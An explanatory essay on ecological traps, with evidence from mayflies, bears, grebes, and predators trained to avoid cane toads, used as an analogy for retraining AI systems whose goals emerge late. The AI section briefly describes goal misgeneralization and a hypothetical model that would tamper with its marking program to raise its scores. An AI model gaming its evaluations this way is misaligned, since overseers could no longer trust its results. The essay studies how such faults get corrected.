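# How populations escape ecological traps, and what this suggests about retraining AI systems whose goals come to light late

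## What an ecological trap is and why it is compared with hidden goals in AI

An ecological trap is a habitat that animals like at least as well as the others available to them, even though they survive or breed worse there. Traps usually appear when people change a landscape faster than the animals in it can adjust. Mayflies are a well-studied example. The young live in water, and the short-lived winged adults mate in swarms and lay their eggs on the surface of a stream or lake. They find water by the light it reflects, which is horizontally polarized, meaning that its waves vibrate mostly in one flat plane. Dry asphalt reflects light in much the same way. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs En Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, watched six species mate and lay eggs on a road beside a creek near Budapest. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all eggs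 laid on a road die. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* cites a count of 1.5 million mayflies in one night on a single lit road surface.

AI developers face a similar problem. Training can leave an AI system with a tendency that is harmless while the system can only answer questions but causes trouble once it can send email or run programs. Can developers train the tendency out before serious harm builds up? Biologists have followed several animal populations through a comparable predicament, and in some cases they know how the animals escaped, how long it took and how many died first.

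### Defining a trap and showing that one exists

Animals can seldom judge directly how well they will do in a place, so they respond to cues, such as a smell, a shape or a pattern of light, that used to indicate its quality. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, used "ecological trap" for a poor choice of habitat that results from following such a cue after the surroundings have changed. They used "evolutionary trap" more broadly, for any decision, such as what to eat or when to breed, in which a once reliable cue now leads to harm.

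A predator that eats a poisonous toad makes a mistake about food, and a butterfly that lays eggs on a plant its caterpillars cannot survive on makes one about egg-laying, so most such cases are strictly evolutionary traps. The distinction is less clear for insects, because the place where a female lays her eggs is also her young's first home. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, count the road where mayflies lay their eggs as an ecological trap.

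Robertson and Hutto also list three things a researcher must show to demonstrate a trap. The animals must prefer the suspect option or like it equally well, some reasonable measure of survival or breeding must differ between the options, and the animals must do worse on the option they prefer, or on one of two they like equally. They call the trap severe if animals prefer the worse option, because it draws them away from good habitat. It is an equal-preference trap if the animals merely fail to tell good from bad.

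Preference is the hard part to establish. Crowding does not prove it, since dominant animals may have forced others into poorer habitat. *Detecting ecological traps in human‐altered landscapes* examines this problem in longspurs, small prairie birds that also nest in Montana crop fields. If longspurs settle in the crop fields as early as on the prairie, or earlier, they may well prefer the fields. If they settle there only after the prairie is full, they are using the fields for lack of space elsewhere, and poor breeding there does not make the fields a trap.

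A choice experiment avoids much of this difficulty, and Kriska and colleagues ran several. They laid sheets of plastic, foil and cloth on the road at dusk, shuffled their positions, and counted the mayflies landing on a small square of each for 30 seconds at a time. At the height of one evening's swarm, 166 landed on the square of shiny black plastic and none on white plastic or aluminium foil. In other trials, matt black cloth about as dark as the plastic attracted almost no mayflies. The light reflected from the plastic was 55 percent polarized and the light from the cloth 9 percent, so the mayflies were probably responding to polarization rather than darkness. These trials compared artificial surfaces with one another, not with the creek. The argument that a road can attract mayflies more strongly than real water depends on how the two reflect light. Ripples broke up the creek's reflection,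 while the road's was even.

Evidence of this quality was scarce for a long time. Robertson and Hutto checked 45 papers that claimed an ecological trap or that other authors had cited as showing one. Eight measured preference acceptably, and five met all the requirements. Two of the three strongest were about insects and polarized light. The evidence has since grown. In their 2019 review, *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, Robertson and Blumstein found 43 papers that demonstrated a trap in species with a known conservation status, covering 100 species. About half of those species were threatened with extinction, though this may be partly because biologists study rare animals more closely.

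An animal's preference, meaning which option it chooses, is different from its performance, meaning how well it or its young do on that option. Hale, Colombo and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, measured both in an Australian midge. Offered water from four wetlands, females preferred to lay in water from the sites with more metal pollution, but their eggs and larvae were not harmed, so there was no trap. Females partly avoided the saltiest water, but some still laid there, and fewer eggs hatched and fewer adults emerged. Someone who measured only preference would have worried about the metals and missed the harm from salt.

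### How a trap ends

A trapped population may learn, evolve or die out. Its members may learn to avoid the harmful option from their own bad experiences or by watching others. The population may evolve if individuals that happen to avoid or tolerate the option leave more young. Schlaepfer and colleagues expect a population to die out if its numbers fall below a critical size before it has adapted. Robertson and Blumstein know of at least one butterfly population that a trap destroyed.

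Which of these happens depends partly on the trap. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, simulated 2,688 networks of habitat patches and found the worst damage where traps made up much of the habitat, strongly attracted animals and severely cut survival or breeding. It also depends on whether the animals can learn. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) notes that an animal that makes a choice only once in its life, or dies from it, has no chance to choose better next time. Genetic change may still help, and the model in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* shows considerable potential for rapid evolution to save populations.

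Exposure to a trap does not guarantee adaptation. In *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) compared four localities in western Mexico, from a reserve with no cars to a town with 257. Car paint is a strong source of polarized reflections, so they expected insects in the town to have become warier of artificial surfaces. They found few differences between the localities, and most species did not go to the polarizing traps at any of them. Perhaps selection was weak, or the insects already had other ways of recognising water. The test also provides little evidence about egg-laying, because the team saw 130 males and six females at its trays and analysed only the males.

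Genetic change can alter either preference or performance. A population of snakes might evolve to refuse toxic toads, or it might evolve resistance to the poison and go on eating them. Both changes reduce deaths, but only refusal corrects the snakes' misdirected choice of prey.

People can also end a trap without changing the animals. Males of a rare jewel beetle used to mob discarded brown beer bottles, whose bumpy bases resembled a cluster of females, and ignore real females nearby. Robertson and Blumstein recount that the manufacturer later removed the bumps, and the males went back to mating with beetles. As far as anyone knows, the males' preferences hadn't changed, so bringing back the old bottles would presumably have brought back the trap.

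### The comparison with AI

Current AI systems get most of their behaviour from training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model so that its outputs score better on tasks the developers have chosen. Nobody writes the resulting goals in by hand. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) stresses that the algorithm favours goals associated with low training error and with qualities such as simplicity, which need not be the goals developers would want. Training therefore corresponds to the past environments that shaped an animal's preferences.

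*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives an example from a video game. The developers wanted an agent to collect a coin, which was at the end of the level during training. The agent learned to go to the end of the level instead. The two goals produced the same behaviour until the coin was placed somewhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that looks right throughout training but turns out to be wrong in use. In biologists' terms, the end of the level was a cue that stopped indicating where the coin was.

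In that game the coin moved, but a trap can also form when a new option appears, as when a road is built beside a creek. The counterpart for an AI system is a new affordance, which is something the system is able to do in its situation. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) gives internet access as an example and distinguishes affordances from capabilities, which are everything a model could do if nothing prevented it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses email to make the same distinction. A model may be capable of corresponding with people, but it cannot do so until someone connects it to a mail system. Apollo Research recommends an audit before developers change a system's affordances, because the change determines which capabilities the system can use.

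The misdirected choice corresponds to a revealed goal, a stable tendency to pursue some outcome that shows only once a system has the means to pursue it. Suppose that training has left a model with a tendency to get high marks however it can. It writes good essays when that is all it can do, but it may alter the marks if it gains access to the marking program. The tendency existed before the access, just as mayflies flew to polarized light long before there were roads. Some researchers would call such behaviour a triggered habit, set off by particular surroundings, and would reserve the word "goal" for an outcome that the model represents internally and works towards. Developers have to stop the behaviour in either case, so the question of how to correct it remains.

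Escape from the trap corresponds to retraining, which means further training that changes a model's behaviour after a fault has come to light. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers routinely refine models after the initial training, and retraining applies the same sort of technique to a fault. Developers can also replace the model with an earlier version (rollback), withdraw the affordance, or narrow the permissions that come with it. Withdrawing an affordance resembles the redesign of the beer bottle, in that the harm stops but the tendency may well remain.

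Writers on AI have drawn on evolution mostly to explain where unwanted goals come from. *Scheming AIs* (2023) mentions the usual version, in which evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans ended up wanting pleasure and status, and some now use contraception. Quintin Pope's objection to the analogy, summarised in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, is that training exposes AI systems to human values directly, whereas evolution could not reward a concept of genetic fitness that early humans lacked. Ecological traps are relevant to a later stage, when a preference already exists and has started to do damage, and they show what it took to change that preference.

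Four questions therefore apply to every case, animal or machine. What supplied the corrective signal? It might be an illness that follows a meal, the deaths of those who chose badly, or a developer noticing something wrong in a log. Did the preference change, or the performance, or only the surroundings? How long did the change take, in generations or weeks, counting from the first harm rather than from when someone noticed it? How many animals were lost in the meantime, or how much damage was done to people and computer systems that had no part in the training?

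## How long a population has to learn or evolve

A trap keeps killing animals or reducing their breeding success until enough of the population choose differently or cope better with what they have chosen. If the population shrinks in the meantime, its survival depends on how fast it shrinks, how fast its behaviour or genes change, and how large it was to begin with. Learning can change an animal within its lifetime, so it is usually quicker than evolution where it works at all. Selection needs at least one generation and often dozens, because it works only through differences in which animals survive and breed.

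### The four steps of learning

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* divides learning into four steps. An animal has to perceive a cue, respond to it, experience the outcome and adjust its behaviour. Human changes to a landscape can interfere with any of them.

In cloudy water, fathead minnows cannot see an unfamiliar predator well enough to learn to respond to it. Animals may also ignore a cue they can sense, because it used to carry no information. Some species time their breeding by day length and ignore a warm winter, since winter temperature was never a good guide to the coming spring.

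An animal's response to something new determines what it can find out. An animal that avoids a harmless new food never discovers that the food is good, and can go on making that mistake indefinitely. One that approaches something harmful gets some evidence, if it survives. Learning doesn't help if the first mistake is fatal or the animal chooses only once, like an insect that lays all her eggs on one plant.

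An animal may make the same choice many times without ever experiencing the outcome. Frogs often leave a pond after laying their eggs, so if the pond now dries out early and the tadpoles die, the mother has no reason to pick a deeper pond next year. Harm can also arrive too quickly for an animal to learn from it. An animal on a railway line may be hit as soon as it notices the train. And some harms are hard to trace to their cause, such as an illness caught from another animal some time before.

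Then the animal has to adjust, and how easily it can depends on its evolutionary history. Many animals learn to avoid a food after one bout of sickness, because learning more slowly could have killed their ancestors. Preferences about where to feed change more slowly. Animals used to food that varies from day to day may treat a run of bad results as bad luck and carry on. Learning is also harder when the harm falls on the animal's young. Gannets that follow fishing boats get an easy meal from discarded fish, but the discards are poor food for their chicks. To give up the habit, a gannet would have to learn to avoid something that rewards it every time.

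A mild first experience avoids the worst of these problems if the animal learns the right lesson from it. The northern quoll, a small marsupial predator, can survive eating a small cane toad and then avoid the large ones that would kill it. Attempts to train Australian predators to avoid toads are based on this principle.

Red-necked grebes managed all four steps, and some still ended up in a trap. Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy...*, studied these waterbirds on carp ponds in eastern Poland, where farmers stock some ponds with newly hatched fish and others with year-old fish. In spring, some of the year-old fish are small enough for an adult grebe to eat, so the ponds that hold them look attractive. By the time the chicks need food, the fish are too big for them to swallow and have made other prey scarce, so many broods fail.

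Grebes that had nested on a poor pond moved to another pond the next year in 33 of 40 cases, compared with 12 of 53 for grebes on good ponds. Of the 33 that moved, 25 went to a pond that had been good the year before, and several had visited their future pond in advance. Moving to a recently good pond after a failure makes sense if conditions persist, but the farmers rotated the fish, so a pond that was good one year was often poor the next. In Kloskowski's statistical analysis, birds from poor ponds were still more likely than birds from good ones to settle on a poor pond the following year.

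### What unaided learning cost grizzly bears

When mistakes are dangerous but not always fatal, only some animals live long enough to learn from them. For example, if each mistake has a one-in-five chance of killing an animal, and an animal must make five mistakes to learn, only about a third of the animals will survive all five.

Grizzly bears in western Canada did considerably worse. Lamb, Ford and colleagues (2020), in *The ecology of human–carnivore coexistence*, combined 41 years of records on 2,669 bears in and around British Columbia, some fitted with collars and others identified from their DNA. The researchers compared survival with an index of human influence that runs from 0 to 64 and is based on population, roads, buildings and night-time lights. People caused 76 percent of the recorded deaths. Land near people offers bears fruit trees, livestock, garbage and roadkill, and earlier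 work in the area had shown that an ecological trap contributed to the losses there.

In the most heavily settled places where bears still live, young bears aged three to six had 7.5 times the adult risk of dying. After the age of three, surviving bears near people shifted their activity towards the night by 2 to 3 percent a year, and their annual survival rose by about the same amount. Wilderness bears showed no significant shift with age. The researchers tracked the same bears as they aged and found that individuals changed their behavior. This suggests that the bears were learning, and that the shift wasn't just the result of day-active bears dying off.

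In rural areas, a bear took about 14 years to reach the survival rate of a wilderness adult, which is above 90 percent a year. Roughly one rural bear in 30 lived to age 14, compared with one in five in wilderness.

The bears learned when to be active, but with age they showed little or no tendency to avoid places where people live. In ecological-trap terms, their preference for settled land persisted while their performance on it improved. The shift to night activity probably helped people too. Collared bears that were mostly active at night were about 71 percent less likely to come into conflict with people in a given year, though only five of the 45 bears in that analysis had any conflict.

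Bear density was rising in many settled parts of western North America, and females near people had at least as many dependent young as females in wilderness, so someone counting bears could easily have missed that bears near people had lower survival. Bears arriving from the wilderness made up the shortfall. Above 12 on the index, local births could no longer replace the bears that died. With each further point, immigrants had to replace another 1 to 2 percent of the population every year. Without immigrants, Lamb and colleagues expect the bears in such places to disappear within 10 to 20 years.

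Each new group of bears also has to learn from the beginning. A young immigrant from the wilderness has had little reason to avoid daylight, so it probably arrives no better prepared than a local bear of the same age. Lamb and colleagues suggest that cubs may pick up safer habits from their mothers, which would speed up learning. They doubt that evolution will help. Immigrants keep diluting any genes that favour caution, and without immigrants the population would die out before those genes could accumulate.

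### The arithmetic of evolutionary rescue

Biologists speak of evolutionary rescue when a shrinking population adapts genetically in time to recover. Gomulkiewicz and Holt (1995), in *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?*, set out a simple model of the race, and Barfield and Holt, in *Evolutionary rescue in novel environments* (2016), restate and extend it. The model follows one trait that many genes influence, such as how strongly an animal is drawn to a certain food. A sudden change in the surroundings makes a new value of the trait the best one, and the population's average is now some way from it. Five quantities matter:

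- d is the distance between the population's average and the new best value.
- P is the variance of the trait, a measure of how much individuals differ.
- h² is heritability, the share of that variance due to additive genetic differences, which offspring inherit from their parents in a predictable way.
- w measures how forgiving the surroundings are. If w is large, an animal far from the best value still does fairly well.
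- W is the average number of offspring per animal that survive to adulthood once the population's average has reached the best value. It must be above 1, or the population could never recover.

In each generation the distance shrinks from d to kd, where

k = (w + (1 − h²)P) / (w + P).

Here k equals 1 − h²P/(w + P), so selection closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap every generation. That fraction is larger if more of the variation is heritable, and smaller if a poor fit to the environment does little harm, because selection is then weak. If h² is zero, k is 1 and the gap stays the same.

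Meanwhile the number of animals, N, changes from one generation to the next according to

ln(next N / current N) = ln W − d² / (2(w + P)).

The population grows if the right-hand side is positive and shrinks if it is negative. The last term is the penalty for being badly suited to the new conditions, and it rises with the square of the distance. Barfield and Holt start from the success of a single perfectly suited animal, Wmax. The W used here is a little lower, at Wmax√(w/(w + P)), because individuals vary and cannot all be perfectly suited.

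An invented population of 10,000 animals has P = 1, w = 4 and W = 1.3, and its average is 3 units from the best value. At first the right-hand side is 0.26 − 0.90 = −0.64, so the population shrinks by 47 percent in the first generation. It starts growing again once the distance falls below about 1.62 units. This takes 6 generations if heritability is 0.5 (k = 0.9) and 31 if it is 0.1 (k = 0.98).

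| Generations after the change | Animals left, heritability 0.5 | Animals left, heritability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 5,285 | 5,285 |
| 6 | 1,612 | 362 |
| 12 | 2,980 | 38 |
| 18 | 10,968 | 9 |

The population with the higher heritability falls to a low of about 1,600 animals after 6 generations and fully recovers by the 18th. The other, with a fifth of the heritability, keeps falling until generation 31, when about 3 animals remain. Its decline lasts about five times as long, but because losses compound each generation, its low point is about 500 times lower.

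In the model, even those 3 animals recover, because the equations never bring a population to exactly zero. Real populations that small usually die out through bad luck, inbreeding or failure to find a mate. Gomulkiewicz and Holt therefore set a critical size and treated any population that fell below it as likely to go extinct. If that size were 100, the population with higher heritability in the example would need to start with about 620 animals to stay above it, and the one with lower heritability would need about 330,000.

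In *Demographic and Genetic Constraints on Evolution*, Gomulkiewicz and Houle (2009) draw the general conclusion from this sort of calculation that a population with a little heritable variation may evolve too slowly to avoid extinction, in which case it fares no better than one that cannot evolve to safety at all. Biologists tend to assume that such a population can reach any favourable state if it has long enough.

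### Small numbers, gradual change and luck

The example treats heritability as constant, which is probably too optimistic for a shrinking population, since small populations tend to lose genetic variation. Barfield and Holt tried a version in which heritability falls as the population shrinks. In one set of calculations, a population that started with 1,000 animals recovered, while an otherwise identical one that started with 700 died out. The smaller population evolved more slowly, so it shrank further, which slowed its evolution again. Barfield and Holt consider this version's link between population size and heritability unrealistically tight.

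They therefore also simulated individual animals, with random mutation, mating and survival. Larger populations did better, but with diminishing returns. Going from 64 breeding adults to 256 helped about as much as going from 256 to 1,024. Most extinctions came soon after the change.

Barfield and Holt then tested how much the starting genes mattered. They let 100 populations evolve separately under the same rules, then put each through the same sudden change 100 times. Populations survived in 44 percent of all runs, but one survived in 98 of its runs and another in only 3. The amount of genetic variation at the moment of the change explained about half of the differences in survival between populations. A good part of the outcome was therefore settled before the change, although an observer would have needed genetic data to know it.

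A gradual change gives a population much better odds than a sudden one. If the best value moves steadily, the population's average follows some distance behind, and the population survives as long as the gap stays small enough. Gomulkiewicz and Houle give a formula for this case from earlier work by Bürger and Lynch. If the best value moves by v each generation, growth eventually settles at

ln W − v²(w + P) / (2(h²P)²).

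In the invented example, this stays positive if v is below about 0.16 at a heritability of 0.5, or below about 0.03 at a heritability of 0.1. The sudden shift of 3 units reduced the population with the lower heritability to about 3 animals. If the same shift were spread evenly over 93 generations or more, that population would never shrink.

Marrec and Bitbol (2020), in *Adapt or perish*, reach a similar result for microbes, whose survival may depend on a single helpful mutation. In their model, the original microbes are certain to die out as conditions worsen, so the population survives only if a suitable mutant appears and spreads in time. A slower decline in conditions improves the chances of smaller populations and those with lower mutation rates. A mutant that appears late is more likely to take over, because it has a greater advantage and fewer competitors, but a dwindling population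 produces fewer mutants.

Random fluctuations make survival harder to predict. Ashander, Chevin and Baskett (2016), in *Predicting evolutionary rescue via evolving plasticity in stochastic environments*, note that many populations may die out even where the average population is expected to persist. They studied animals whose development responds to conditions early in life. This flexibility can save a population quickly, but if early conditions stop predicting later ones, the animals develop for the wrong conditions and the risk of extinction rises. The grebes had a comparable problem with last year's ponds.

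### Models of populations in traps

In the models so far, the whole population faces the new conditions, but animals in an ecological trap often have somewhere better to go and prefer the trap. Robertson and Blumstein note that the view of traps as a threat to whole populations rests almost entirely on simulations of this situation, so the results below describe what could happen and why.

Kokko and Sutherland (2001), in *Ecological traps in changing environments*, modelled birds that settled first in the better of two habitats and used the other once the first was full. Kokko and Sutherland then lowered breeding success in the preferred habitat without changing the birds' preference. In a large population the damage was limited, because crowding still forced many birds into what was now the better habitat. As numbers fell, the worse habitat had room for all of them. The birds therefore did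 worst when there were fewest of them, whereas a shrinking population usually gets some relief from competition.

This can wipe out a population even when plenty of good habitat remains. In the simulations, disasters halved survival in 3 percent of years. When breeding success in the favoured habitat fell by 35 percent, more than half of the populations that kept their old preference died out within 200 years. When it fell by 40 percent, the figure reached 90 percent. No population died out if its members switched preference at once.

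Kokko and Sutherland also compared slower ways of switching. Where birds differed widely in their inherited preferences, selection worked nearly as well as an immediate switch. Where preferences varied half as much, many populations died out or got stuck at very low numbers before the better preference became common. Selection worked better in short-lived birds with large broods than in long-lived birds with small ones.

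Learning showed the opposite pattern. The simulated birds stayed with a habitat after breeding successfully and switched after a failure. If half the adults die each year, half the breeders are always beginners who haven't yet had a chance to learn, compared with a fifth if only a fifth die. A long-lived species therefore benefits more from the same ability to learn.

Birds did best with an even simpler rule, which was to prefer the kind of habitat they had hatched in. Birds that followed it never died out in these simulations. A good habitat produces more young than a bad one, so most young birds had hatched somewhere good and could choose well without any experience of failure. However, in the network simulations by Hale and colleagues, a preference for places like the birthplace usually softened the effect of traps on population growth but in some cases made it worse, since an animal raised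 in a trap may look for another one.

How the trap arose also matters. Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson, in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, simulated migratory birds in landscapes with room for about 1,000 birds. Numbers grew by about 7 percent a year in the best habitat and 2 percent in the second best. In one scenario, the best habitat deteriorated until birds there could no longer replace themselves, though they still preferred it. In the other, the original habitats stayed the same, but land the birds had never used became an attractive habitat where they also could not replace themselves.

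To follow the birds' preferences over time, the researchers used the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change. For a preference g and a bird's contribution to the next generation w (a different quantity from the w above), it reads

change in average g = (Cov(w, g) + E(wΔg)) / average w.

The covariance, Cov(w, g), is positive when birds with a stronger preference for good habitat contribute more to the next generation. The second term, an average over all birds, accounts for how far offspring differ from their parents. If offspring reliably inherit their parents' preference, a positive covariance steadily moves the population away from the trap.

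For the same amount of equally bad habitat, extinction was more likely when the old habitat had deteriorated than when a new trap had appeared. This was partly because birds that changed their preference after deterioration had only the second-best habitat to go to, where numbers grow slowly. When a trap was added, the best habitat was still there. The researchers counted a population as having escaped only if it survived for 100 years and no longer preferred the bad habitat on average. Some populations survived the century but still preferred the trap, and the researchers put these in a separate category.

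## Teaching Australian predators to avoid cane toads

Many Australian predators never learn to avoid cane toads, because the first one they attack kills them. People brought the toads from Hawaii to Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugar cane. The toads failed to control the beetles and spread across the tropics. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* gives their range as more than 1.2 million square kilometres.

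A cane toad looks like an edible frog to a predator. Its poison acts on the heart and is very different from the toxins of native frogs, so local predators have evolved little defence against it. Most die within minutes of trying to eat an adult toad, according to *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues, 2024).

Cane toads seem to be an equal-preference trap, at least for freshwater crocodiles. In *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey*, crocodiles that had never lived with toads took 262 toad baits and 290 chicken baits. Where toads were established, crocodiles took 5 toad baits and 19 chicken baits, and cameras showed many of them inspecting or seizing a toad without eating it.

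Some river populations of freshwater crocodiles fell by 65 to 77 percent after toads arrived. Yellow-spotted monitors, large lizards that Australians call goannas, declined by more than 90 percent. Northern quolls, which are about the size of a cat, died out in several parts of Kakadu National Park in the Northern Territory. O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010), in *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, point out that reducing the number of toads would not save the quolls, because a single toad can kill a quoll. Even on nights when the researchers saw few toads, some of the quolls they were following found one within hours and died attacking it.

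### Why small predators learn and large ones die

A small toad carries much less poison than a large one, so a predator that can only eat small toads usually survives its first one. Marbled frogs and planigales (mouse-sized marsupial predators) learn to avoid toads after a few encounters, without human help. *Behavioural responses of carnivorous marsupials (Planigale maculata) to toxic invasive cane toads*, by Llewelyn, Webb and colleagues, describes how planigales learned this rapidly when toads reached the Northern Territory.

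A large predator can learn the same way if the first toad it meets is small. In a case reported in the Western Australian magazine LANDSCOPE, a wild goanna named Macca ate the first small toad researchers offered it. A month later it examined another closely and left it alone. It was still alive in toad-infested country when the study ended three years later.

Cane toads tend to invade as adults and breed once they have settled, according to Scientific American's *Releasing Baby Cane Toads Teaches Predators to Avoid Toxic Adults*. By the time there are small toads for a goanna to learn from, the adults have already killed most of the goannas. Training programmes try to reverse that order by introducing small toads first.

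### How conditioned taste aversion works

Conditioned taste aversion is the learned avoidance of a food that has made an animal ill. The aversion is usually strongest when the food is new to the animal, so training predators this way is well suited to invading prey species. People have also used it to discourage coyotes and wolves from killing lambs, crows from eating the eggs of endangered birds, and black bears from stealing army rations.

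Trainers can make a predator sick in two ways. They can add a nausea-inducing chemical to a piece of toad that is too small to kill or has had its poison glands removed. The chemical should have no taste or smell, or the predator may learn to avoid it and keep eating toads. Trainers can also let the predator eat a small live toad and get sick from the toad's poison.

Training changes a quoll's preference for toads but doesn't make it less vulnerable to their poison, so a trained quoll has to refuse every large toad it meets for the rest of its life.

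### Trained quolls among wild toads

O'Donnell and her colleagues worked with 62 young quolls bred in captivity near Darwin. They gave 31 of them a dead toad weighing less than 2 grams, dosed with thiabendazole, a drug that causes nausea. The other 31 received no training. A day or two later, the researchers offered some of the quolls a live toad. Four untrained males attacked it. One trained male bit the toad and let go at once, and no female in either group attacked.

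The team then fitted the quolls with radio collars and released them at five sites where toads were common. Toads killed at least five of the 17 untrained males, and two trained males died after attacking large toads. The estimated chance of surviving from one day to the next was 0.88 for trained males and 0.58 for untrained males. For females, it was 0.94 with training and 0.84 without.

These estimates make survival look worse than it was, because they count quolls that left the study area as lost. They are more useful for comparing the groups. The evidence for males is strong, since the researchers saw how several of them died. It is weaker for females, because the team confirmed no toad deaths among females in either group. The researchers also followed most animals for only about a week, too short a time to learn much about how long the effects of training lasted. At least four of the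 released quolls were still alive after four months, however.

A later release provided some longer-term evidence. Territory Wildlife Park's *Quoll* records that staff released trained quolls in Kakadu in December 2009 and February 2010. Cremona, Spencer and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding the last supper*, used DNA to identify the mothers of 12 quolls born there in the wild. Trained females had bred, and their children and grandchildren had survived among toads without training from people. Family relationships alone cannot show whether the young learned from their mothers, met a small toad before a large one, or inherited some wariness.

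### Teacher toads for goannas

Ward-Fear, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *Ecological immunization*, trained wild goannas about three months before toads were due to arrive. They offered each lizard a small live toad with some of its venom squeezed out. They counted the 22 goannas that bit the toad as trained and the 44 that ignored it as untrained. Because the lizards' own behaviour determined their group, the trained animals were the ones readier to bite a toad, which probably made it harder to show that the training worked.

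Before training, 52 percent of the goannas ate the toad they were offered, and afterwards 1 percent did. At the southern site, 40 percent of the trained goannas survived for 400 days, while all the untrained ones died within 200. At the northern site, half of each group was still alive after 300 days. Toads reached that site later and in smaller numbers, so the training had less chance to make a difference.

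Catching goannas one at a time is impractical across a region as large and rugged as the Kimberley, in north-western Australia, so the researchers brought young toads to the goannas. They caught female toads that were about to lay, and moved the eggs or tadpoles to places that adult toads would reach within a few months. As they explain in The Conversation's *We can't eradicate deadly cane toads*, this moved young toads around without adding to the total. Over two wet seasons, they released about 200,000 eggs, tadpoles and young toads at three of seven sites. They used cameras and punctured sardine tins to count goannas at all seven before and after the invasion.

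Goannas had been equally abundant at the two sets of sites beforehand. Their numbers fell by up to 94 percent at the four sites without young toads. *Young 'teachers' help native wildlife avoid deadly cane toads* (Molloy, 2024) reports that numbers at the three sites with young toads ended at between 35 and 140 percent of their earlier level. At least one of these sites therefore lost nearly two-thirds of its goannas, so protection there was far from complete. These figures also don't show the average benefit, because the 94 percent decline comes from the worst of the untreated sites. Still, goannas remained abundant at the sites where young toads came first, while they almost disappeared from the others.

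### Baits for freshwater crocodiles

Freshwater crocodiles are most at risk late in the dry season, when rivers shrink to pools where hungry crocodiles gather and toads come to drink. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues worked with the Bunuba Rangers, an Indigenous land-management team, to put out 2,395 baits in four Kimberley gorge systems. Each bait was a dead toad without its head, organs or poison glands. They injected the baits with lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea, and hung them just above the water.

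The rangers replaced the baits for five nights in a row. Crocodiles ate 92 percent of the toad baits on the first day and 51 percent on the fifth. To check whether the crocodiles were just full, the team also hung up pieces of chicken on the first and last days. In one isolated pool, crocodiles took 96 percent of the toads and 92 percent of the chicken on the first day, and 26 percent of the toads but still 76 percent of the chicken on the fifth. *Scientists condition crocodiles to avoid killer cane toads* (Molloy, 2024) reports that the rangers' coordinator, Paul Bin Busu, noticed crocodiles beginning to smell the toads before eating them.

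The crocodiles might have learned to avoid salty bait while remaining willing to eat live toads. The researchers could have tested this by offering an unsalted toad alongside the salted one, but they did not. They think an aversion to salt is unlikely because these crocodiles swallow small prey whole and are used to brackish water.

The number of deaths in the wild therefore matters. At Danggu, a gorge that toads reached in 2019, rangers on daily boat tours had been recording dead crocodiles for years. Roundwater, a group of pools 5 kilometres downstream, was the only unbaited comparison site. The percentages below are shares of the estimated local population.

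| Year | Dead crocodiles at Danggu, baited in 2021 | Dead crocodiles at Roundwater, never baited |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 (0.5%) | no count given |
| 2019 | 60 (33%) | no count given |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 | 12 (about 6%) | 8 (40%) |
| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

Ward-Fear and colleagues report an immediate 95 percent drop in deaths at Danggu. They compare the three deaths that followed the baiting in 2021 with the totals for whole earlier seasons. Crocodiles there die between July and November, and the team baited in September and October, so those three deaths cover only the end of a season. Nine crocodiles had died by the time the baiting finished, which suggests that deaths may already have been well below the previous year's level before the baits could have had their full effect.

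The 2022 count is a fairer test because it covers a whole season. Danggu lost 11 percent of its crocodiles that year, about a third of the rate in 2019 and 2020, while deaths at Roundwater stayed high. Roundwater had only 20 to 30 crocodiles, however, and one small comparison site cannot rule out other causes.

In the other gorges, the team baited during the first dry season after toads arrived. It found eight dead crocodiles there before or during the baiting and recorded none in 2022. Nobody can know how many would have died without the baiting, but these gorges did not have the mass deaths that occurred in other rivers after toads arrived.

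### Why training failed in the Kimberley

The largest test with quolls went badly. Indigo, Kelly and colleagues (*Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level*, 2023) put out thiabendazole baits for three wild populations in the Kimberley between November 2015 and November 2017, and left four others unbaited. They used camera traps to estimate each population's size up to four times before toads arrived and twice afterwards.

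After the toads invaded, quoll numbers fell by 65 percent at the untreated sites and by 94 percent at the treated ones. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers had expected the treated sites to have the smaller decline.

The aversion seems to have worn off, since the team's trials indicate that most quolls had lost it by 120 days after training. If toads reached a site more than four months after the last bait, most of the quolls there would have been about as ready to attack them as untrained quolls.

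Earlier studies had reported longer-lasting aversions, but Indigo and colleagues suggest that some of the animals in those studies may have been born wary of toads, an inherited trait that selection can favour. If a researcher trains quolls, releases them among toads and examines the survivors months later, some of the animals that refuse toads would have done so without training. The descendants of the trained females in Kakadu may also have inherited their wariness, since their mothers were survivors.

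Fading memory explains why training might do no good, but not why the treated populations did worse, since a population that forgets the lesson should fare about as well as one that never had it. Indigo and colleagues also consider that the dose in the baits may have been too low. That could have done harm, because a quoll that eats toad meat and feels fine may learn that toads are food. The researchers do not have evidence that this happened.

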